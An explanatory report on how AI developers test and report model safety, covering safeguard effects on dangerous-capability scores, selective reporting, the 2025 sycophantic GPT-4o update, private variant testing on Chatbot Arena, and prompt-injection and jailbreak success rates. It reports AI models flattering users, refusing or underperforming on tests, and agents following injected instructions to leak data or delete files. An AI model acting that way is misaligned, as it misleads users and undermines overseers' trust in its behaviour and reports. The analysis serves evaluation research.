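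The same virology test made o3 look no better than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both on the version it recommends, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The single-answer version had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so the choice is no sign of bad faith.

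Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them from companies that already published more than most.

### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM asks developers to report which safeguards were on during a test because the safeguards change what a score means, as they did for Claude Sonnet 5 on CyberGym. Results without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the model or breaking its protections, while results with safeguards show whether they hold under attack.

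In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) used four older models to show why a reader needs results both with and without safeguards. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

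| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on a measure of knowledge alone, even though GPT-4o complied more than three times as often. A measure of compliance alone makes o1 look no worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro and doesn't show that o1 would give more capable help with chemistry to anyone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

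At the time, OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic published results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google only for the finished Gemini 1.5, so comparing their figures meant comparing an unprotected model with a protected one. Google's choice was more flattering, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability until somebody finds a way around them. However, Anthropic's results gave no evidence that its safeguards worked.

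Removing the safeguards doesn't entirely solve the problem. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5.1 it trained without them still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. The company does not think this affected its conclusions.

### How reports compare in 2026

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed which tests of dangerous abilities eight companies had disclosed for a leading model:

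| Subject of the tests | Some testing disclosed | None mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cybersecurity | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Scheming and misalignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

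The level of detail varies widely within the middle column. On biological and chemical weapons, Meta disclosed that it had tested Llama 4 but not how. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described its biological tests at length but ran no chemical tests.

By September 2026 the leading developers were publishing far more. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The extra length has not made the models easier to compare, because developers often run different tests, and when they share a benchmark they may use different tools, settings or subsets of the questions.

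Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. It includes several details that STREAM calls for, such as the version of the model used in each test, the score that Anthropic would consider notable and, for the virology test, human experts' scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on that test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated the test's software. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but a developer that published results from only one version could have chosen which model appeared more capable in virology.

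The card also reports a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work biologically. The result was reassuring, so a company focused on looking safe would have kept the test.

This much detail lets outsiders argue with the conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. But it finds the evidence thin, because the judgement depends heavily on a panel of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. According to Anthropic's card, two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable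 specialist's, while the third gave it 0 out of 4.

The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation in a test of RNA design. The human participants had two to three hours, which would cost roughly $300 to $750 at the specialist wages the review cites. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. A larger budget might have raised its score. Anthropic also disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders examine other risks.

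The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's elicitation in tests of automated research and scheming, but asks the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. For example, no test score settles whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts under the threshold for novel weapons.

Google spreads its evidence over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the evaluation approach and known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separately covers severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, such as weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but Campsie and colleagues consider the card for the later Grok 4.6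 the company's first extensive one.

Reports also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later. Among other changes, it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI recorded the revision in a public change log, which is good practice, but journalists and customers who read the card in launch week, when it got the most attention, did not see the fuller caveat.

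### Why developers publish, and why they hold back

A developer can gain from making the same model look strong in one chapter of its report and weak in another. High scores on coding or mathematics attract customers, and so do some dangerous skills. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity. Governments may read that as a warning, but it also advertises the models to companies that want to find vulnerabilities in their own software.

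A high score on weapons tests mostly has drawbacks for the developer. For models that may give substantial help with a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic uses classifiers that monitor requests in real time, along with access controls and a bug bounty. The classifiers also block some legitimate requests from biologists. A developer that wanted to avoid these drawbacks could test the model with poor tools and little time, then report that it had found no dangerous ability.

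None of the audits shows that a developer did so on purpose. Anthropic did the opposite on known weapons, applying its safeguards although it was not certain that the model had reached the threshold. But this caution can also shorten a report. Anthropic says that once the safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The best evidence on motives comes from ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted with people at commercial and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and that bias worries them less. A third said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything" for fear of looking bad.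 This last remark comes close to an admission of selective reporting, but the speaker was describing companies in general, not a specific result that had been withheld.

Developers also have good commercial reasons to disclose. Corporate customers and regulators ask for evidence, and outside experts can find mistakes in a method only if they can read about it. A developer that exaggerates its score on a public benchmark risks exposure as soon as outsiders test the released model. That risk is much smaller for tests run on a model without its safeguards, because outsiders can rarely get access to that version.

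Developers can reasonably defend much of what they leave out. Details of a weapons-related test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish its confirmation in the report. Published test questions can leak into training data, though releasing a single sample question would do little damage. Elicitation methods may be trade secrets. Researchers don't yet have reliable methods for evaluating subjects such as privacy and working conditions, and one interviewee called designing new ones "incredibly time consuming".

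Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, are slow and expensive. So Anthropic may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible as long as the company correctly judges beforehand which models don't advance the frontier.

The three companies that Reed and colleagues examined had promised to test for these risks voluntarily. They published more than their rivals, which gave critics more to criticise, while companies that published almost nothing did not appear in the comparison. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that it is safer to publish less. California and the EU have since made some reporting compulsory, so the largest developers can withhold less.

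### When an omission hides a bad result

Suppose three developers each report that their model passed eight safety tests. The first ran only those eight. The second ran ten and left out the two its model failed. The third also ran ten but left out two after finding a bug in the scoring. Their reports would look identical and score the same on every audit described above. To identify the second developer, an outsider would have to know which tests each developer ran, what the results were, and why any were left out.

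The public record usually shows that a developer left something out, but not why. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and on April 9 Fortune (2025) reported that the company had still not published a safety report, despite promises it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. After publishing a short model card, Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both explanations concern which models need a report and give no information about the test results. The companies also decide what counts as a family or as the frontier. The governance expert quoted by Fortune pointed out that a version adapted for cybersecurity, for example, can behave very differently from the model it came from.

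Outsiders can also read too much into what a developer leaves out. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviews the public documentation of 14 image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material. Among the systems that had a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject. Several popular generators, including Midjourney, had no card. The researchers warn against concluding that the other companies had no safeguards, because the review covered only public documents.

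Selective reporting has done great harm in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that energy and asbestos companies called their products harmless when their own research had found otherwise. Proving such concealment requires comparing what a company knew with what it told the public, which nobody can do from published material alone. These precedents are a reason to want access to AI developers' internal results, but they are not evidence that AI developers have done the same.

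*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses arrangements in which evaluators work inside a company and see material that it does not publish. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and none of the four had the right to approve the text. The published report still lacks some supporting context, and METR did not mark every omission. The paper also predicts disputes over near misses, which a developer may want to leave out because nobody came to harm, even if the incident exposed a serious weakness.

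## User approval as the measure: GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena in 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and gave an unusually full account of how it had weighed its test results before the launch. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. People who tried it before the launch had liked it. In April, researchers also challenged the results of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. OpenAI and the leaderboard's operators had both used how much people liked an answer as a measure of its quality.

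### How the flattering update got through

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, and users complained at once. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged on May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and had begun restoring an earlier version on April 28.

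In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

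OpenAI used four kinds of evidence in its launch decision. Most of the following account comes from OpenAI, and the rest comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
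| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests, which gave some users the new version | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and came back more often |
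| Expert testers' impressions | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

Only the expert testers raised concerns about the update. OpenAI considered whether to hold it back over a few people's subjective impressions when its metrics were good, and decided to launch. The decision was understandable, because experienced testers can dislike a change merely because it is a change, and a company that let every vague misgiving stop a release would release very little.

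But the A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked, because they counted thumbs up and down, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs up. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were better off, since users can give a thumbs up to flattery as well as to good advice.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, unless the discussion in that channel never became a formal finding.

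OpenAI's launch tests did not track sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, which don't include ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a business plan.

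OpenAI had a commercial reason to value the user-approval signals it relied on. By April 2025, the ChatGPT team was treating the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. A company spokesperson told the Times that returning users show that the product is useful. This commercial interest helps explain why OpenAI had good ways to measure approval but none to measure flattery, though it doesn't show that anyone left out a sycophancy test to protect usage.

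### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

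OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party listing of benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5, where lower is better. Some users found the new model cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was still under pressure to win users' approval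 after the incident, although it now had some measurements of sycophancy to weigh against that pressure.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, reports another conflict between the company's tests. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model, so the violation rate roughly tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests with users. It said it would investigate the mismatch. These online tests looked for bad responses and not just approval, which makes them much better evidence than the A/B results of 2025. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the cases that matter most may be too rare to show up in a short online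 trial.

The card covers emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well run such a test without publishing it.

### How researchers measure sycophancy in 2026

Researchers use many tests of sycophancy, and the tests measure different things. Some are older than the GPT-4o update. The definitions below draw on *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026).

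| Test | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' opinion questions | How often the model's answer matches an opinion the user has stated |
| SycEval | How often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects |
| SYCON Bench | How soon, and how often, the model changes its position under sustained pressure |
| SycophancyEval's feedback test | Whether the model judges the same work differently when the user claims to have written it or to like it |
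| ELEPHANT | How often the model affirms the user, avoids direct disagreement or accepts a doubtful assumption |

ELEPHANT also includes pairs of stories that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides. A model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is being sycophantic to at least one of them.

A perfect score on some of these tests would be a bad sign. A model that never changed its answer would score zero on SycEval's measure, but it would also ignore users who were right. SycEval has a separate measure for changes from a wrong answer to a correct one, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls for remedies that preserve a model's ability to update. If the opinion questions had two possible answers and users were evenly split between them, a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time.

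Naveed and Fain tested whether users' ratings track these scores. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions were instructed to please the user, one more strongly than the other, and the baseline had neither instruction. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Separately, 200 people discussed contested policies with one of the four versions, and 198 got feedback from one of them on emails they had written.

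The participants rated the objective version significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the baseline and the version that gave in almost every time. A developer who relied on such ratings in an A/B test would have rejected the most reliable version and might not have identified the least reliable one. The participants never faced the factual questions, though, and the quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the sycophancy may have done them little harm on these tasks. Other studies have found harm. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

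Developers can also look for sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so an average over all subjects would have hidden their higher rates.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

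Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, publicly ranks models by user approval. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer.

The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired contests into ratings. Each model *i* has a strength *π*ᵢ, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

*π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

Arena converts models' strengths into scores. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

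*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find out who was testing unreleased versions, Singh, Nan and colleagues also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how anonymous models identified themselves. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

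Developers could see all their variants' scores and did not have to publish every result. This is the selective reporting described earlier, but on a leaderboard run by a third party. Singh and colleagues didn't have the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena could say how much Meta had gained from this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a small experiment on what testing multiple variants could achieve. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, submitted under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also uses a simulation to estimate the gain from testing many variants, but it gives two different figures. The section summary reports about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20 variants.

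The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. In its own simulation, based on real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle.

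Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had submitted its own models to Arena, as they disclosed. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to customers including AI labs, according to its *FAQ*.

### The best of 27

Much of the dispute comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a developer submits *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true score of *μ*. Each measured score differs from *μ* by a random error with standard deviation *s*, roughly the typical size of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest measured score will on average be

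*μ* + *c* × *s*

where *c* depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A developer that tests 27 identical models and publishes the best result will therefore overstate its model by about two standard deviations. (A critic who published the worst of the 27 would understate it by the same amount.)

The size of *s* depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its contests, *s* is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming no ties and opponents whose scores are already well established. That gives 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. The average overstatement, in points, is then:

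| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Quadrupling the number of votes halves the bias, while testing 50 variants instead of 10 raises it by less than 50%. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the bias is close to the 11 points Arena found in its more detailed simulation. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the same pattern and calls the effect tiny.

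Whether 13 points is tiny depends on how close together the leaderboard's scores are. In the Cohere experiment, 17 points made a difference of four places. Arena is right that such a gap is ordinary noise. With the reported uncertainty, two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the objection stands, because a developer allowed to pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

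Voting noise is too small to explain the larger gains in the paper's simulation, so the variants would have to differ in quality. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27, both well above the voting noise.

Real differences change what the winning score means. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of *t*, the best measured score will exceed the average variant's true score by *c* × √(*t*² + *s*²). The part of this that comes from luck is

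*c* × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

and the rest is a real advantage of the chosen variant. With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and true scores that vary by 20 points, the winner will measure about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. With identical variants, all 13 points were luck. Testing variants that really differ therefore gives a higher score but a smaller exaggeration, which supports Arena's argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

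That defence assumes that the developer releases the model that won and that voters' preferences are the right definition of "best". Meta's Llama 4 launch tested both assumptions.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the Maverick model the public could download wrote differently, without the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the public version came in around 32nd when LMArena ranked it. Several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked higher.

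Luck would probably separate identical models by a handful of places, not thirty, and the two Mavericks were different models. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder (2025). Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of variants. The label was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model with that score was unavailable to them.

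More votes would not have fixed this. They would have given a more precise score for the wrong model.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw any, and suggested a limit of about three private variants per developer at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple unreleased variants and see the results privately. Developers can also withdraw a private variant partway through testing, whereas tests of public models run to the end.

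Arena changed how it labels scores from anonymous tests. It first planned to call a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule it introduced that September, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is broader and vaguer. Any score from an anonymous test is "preliminary" once the model goes public, until it has "enough" fresh votes.

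Votes cast after release reduce the bias, because nobody has selected them for being favourable. How quickly they reduce it depends on whether Arena keeps counting the earlier votes. If it counts all votes together, the 13-point bias from 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and 3 points after 9,000. If it dropped the votes from before the release, the bias would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise until the new votes came in.

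Arena also tightened its rules on matching the tested model to the product, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

Private testing also gives developers prompts from Arena's users, which they can use to improve their models, and labels can't remove this benefit. Each variant tested collects more prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model with 70% Arena data, its win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen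 ArenaHard because its rankings closely match those on the live site. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers who ran them.

### Missing metric or lucky draw

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI also chose its GPT-4o update from many candidates. Its engineers kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, tested those on users, and released the version users liked most. That version probably didn't win by luck, since its flattery was obvious as soon as everyone had the model. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in its choice.

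Suppose that candidate models differ in usefulness and flattery, that the two are unrelated and vary equally, and that users' approval is their sum. When the developer picks the most popular candidate, half of the expected gain in approval comes from flattery. Collecting more votes doesn't change that share. To reduce it, the developer needs a separate measurement of flattery or of how useful the advice turned out to be.

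Choosing the best of many noisy scores creates a bias that can be removed by holding a second round of votes on the winner or publishing every variant's score, without a new metric. Neither fix would have helped OpenAI, whose problem was sycophancy, and a sycophancy test would not correct a score inflated by luck on Arena. Llama 4 had both kinds of problem, because Meta published a selected score and the voters had rewarded a style that the released model didn't have.

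Arena has since begun to measure more than approval. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by what happens in real sessions, such as retries and users' corrections. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished a task. These metrics also depend on Arena's choices. In September Arena redefined "steerability", which had measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The old version gave no credit to a model that made no mistake, so Arena now counts every turn it can judge. The change is sensible, and Arena explained it publicly. It also favoured the newest frontier models, which need fewer corrections and whose makers are among the customers Arena hopes to serve.

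## Prompt injection: how one product can score zero and still fail

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a webpage, email or file. If the agent follows them as though its user had written them, it may send private data to a stranger, delete files or spend money.

Developers measure this danger with an attack success rate. In summer 2026 Anthropic published two rates of zero for Claude Opus 5, both with a safeguard called auto mode switched on. Before the end of August, an independent researcher got past auto mode in most of his reported runs. Nobody has shown that either rate was wrong for the attacks in the tests, but those attacks did not include his.

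### What goes into an attack success rate

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan never succeeded when the model used extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts), even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's previous model had also scored zero against this attacker, so the company asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The new attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6, with the same settings, in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic published both results, but a company that kept the old test could have reported a zero.

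Some tests replay a fixed set of known attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker that changes its approach after a failure. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic warned that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". Its adaptive tests are harsher than real life in one respect, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing. Earlier cards also reported on a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

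Evaluators can count successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In a coding test of Opus 5 without safeguards, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, or 32.5%. The percentage of scenarios can only rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts.

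Changing the scenarios in a test can make its results impossible to compare over time. In February's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking succeeded in 0.29% of attempts across 389 scenarios. In July, the rate for its successor, Opus 4.8, was 31.5% across 129 scenarios. Anthropic had replaced the scenarios between the two tests, so the more than hundredfold rise is not evidence that the newer model was more vulnerable.

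Safeguards affect these results, as they do in tests of dangerous abilities, and can also hide differences between models. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored zero in the July browser test with auto mode on. With safeguards off, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5 (3.70% of attempts compared with 0.93%).

Finally, evaluators have to choose how to decide whether an attack worked. Anthropic's browser test uses a program that checks what happened in the simulated environment. Other tests use a language model or a set of rules to judge the model's answer, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

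### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack will succeed, given a defined range of attacks, set of conditions and criterion for success. In their view, comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a good estimate of its own probability, which they call measurement validity.

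A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had. The researchers found a similar mismatch in a study of jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. The study compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 answers to each harmful prompt with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one answer per prompt with the rival method.

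If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that they all do. With *p* at 1% and 392 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. A method that rarely works on a single attempt can therefore score close to 100% if the evaluator allows enough attempts.

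Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending 160 harmful prompts to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. They generated 50 answers to each prompt, with the model's randomness set high. At least one answer complied for 83% of the prompts. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on this model. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but repetition without a jailbreak seems to have come close to the best jailbreak. The researchers don't claim that the rival method in the Llama 2 13B study was superior, since nobody had tested the two methods on equal terms.

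Giving both sides the same number of attempts and the same judge still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the true success rate is *α*, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × *α* + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose half the attacks against each of two models succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the successes against the first model and counts 30% of the failures as successes, it will report a 60% success rate. If it catches 76% of the successes against the second and counts 16% of the failures as successes, it will report 46%. The 14-point difference between these equally vulnerable models comes entirely from the judge's errors.

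### What happens when the attacker tries again

Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 show how badly the formula for repeated attempts can fail. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, the stronger Gray Swan attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts success in 86% of scenarios after 10 attempts and 99% after 24. It also predicts that the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a scenario is about one in a hundred million billion.

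The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic says the July version of the test had 14 scenarios, so this fits attackers breaking 11 of them and apparently failing in the other three despite 200 attempts at each. According to the formula, an attacker should have reached 78.6% after eight attempts.

The formula fails because 17.8% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose the attack never works in three of the 14 scenarios and works 22.7% of the time in each of the others. The average is then 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in 11 scenarios and has failed in the other three. The real scenarios must vary more than that, but this split reproduces both published figures. To use the formula correctly, an evaluator has to apply it to each scenario and then average the results. When difficulty varies, this always gives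 a lower figure than applying the formula to the average rate.

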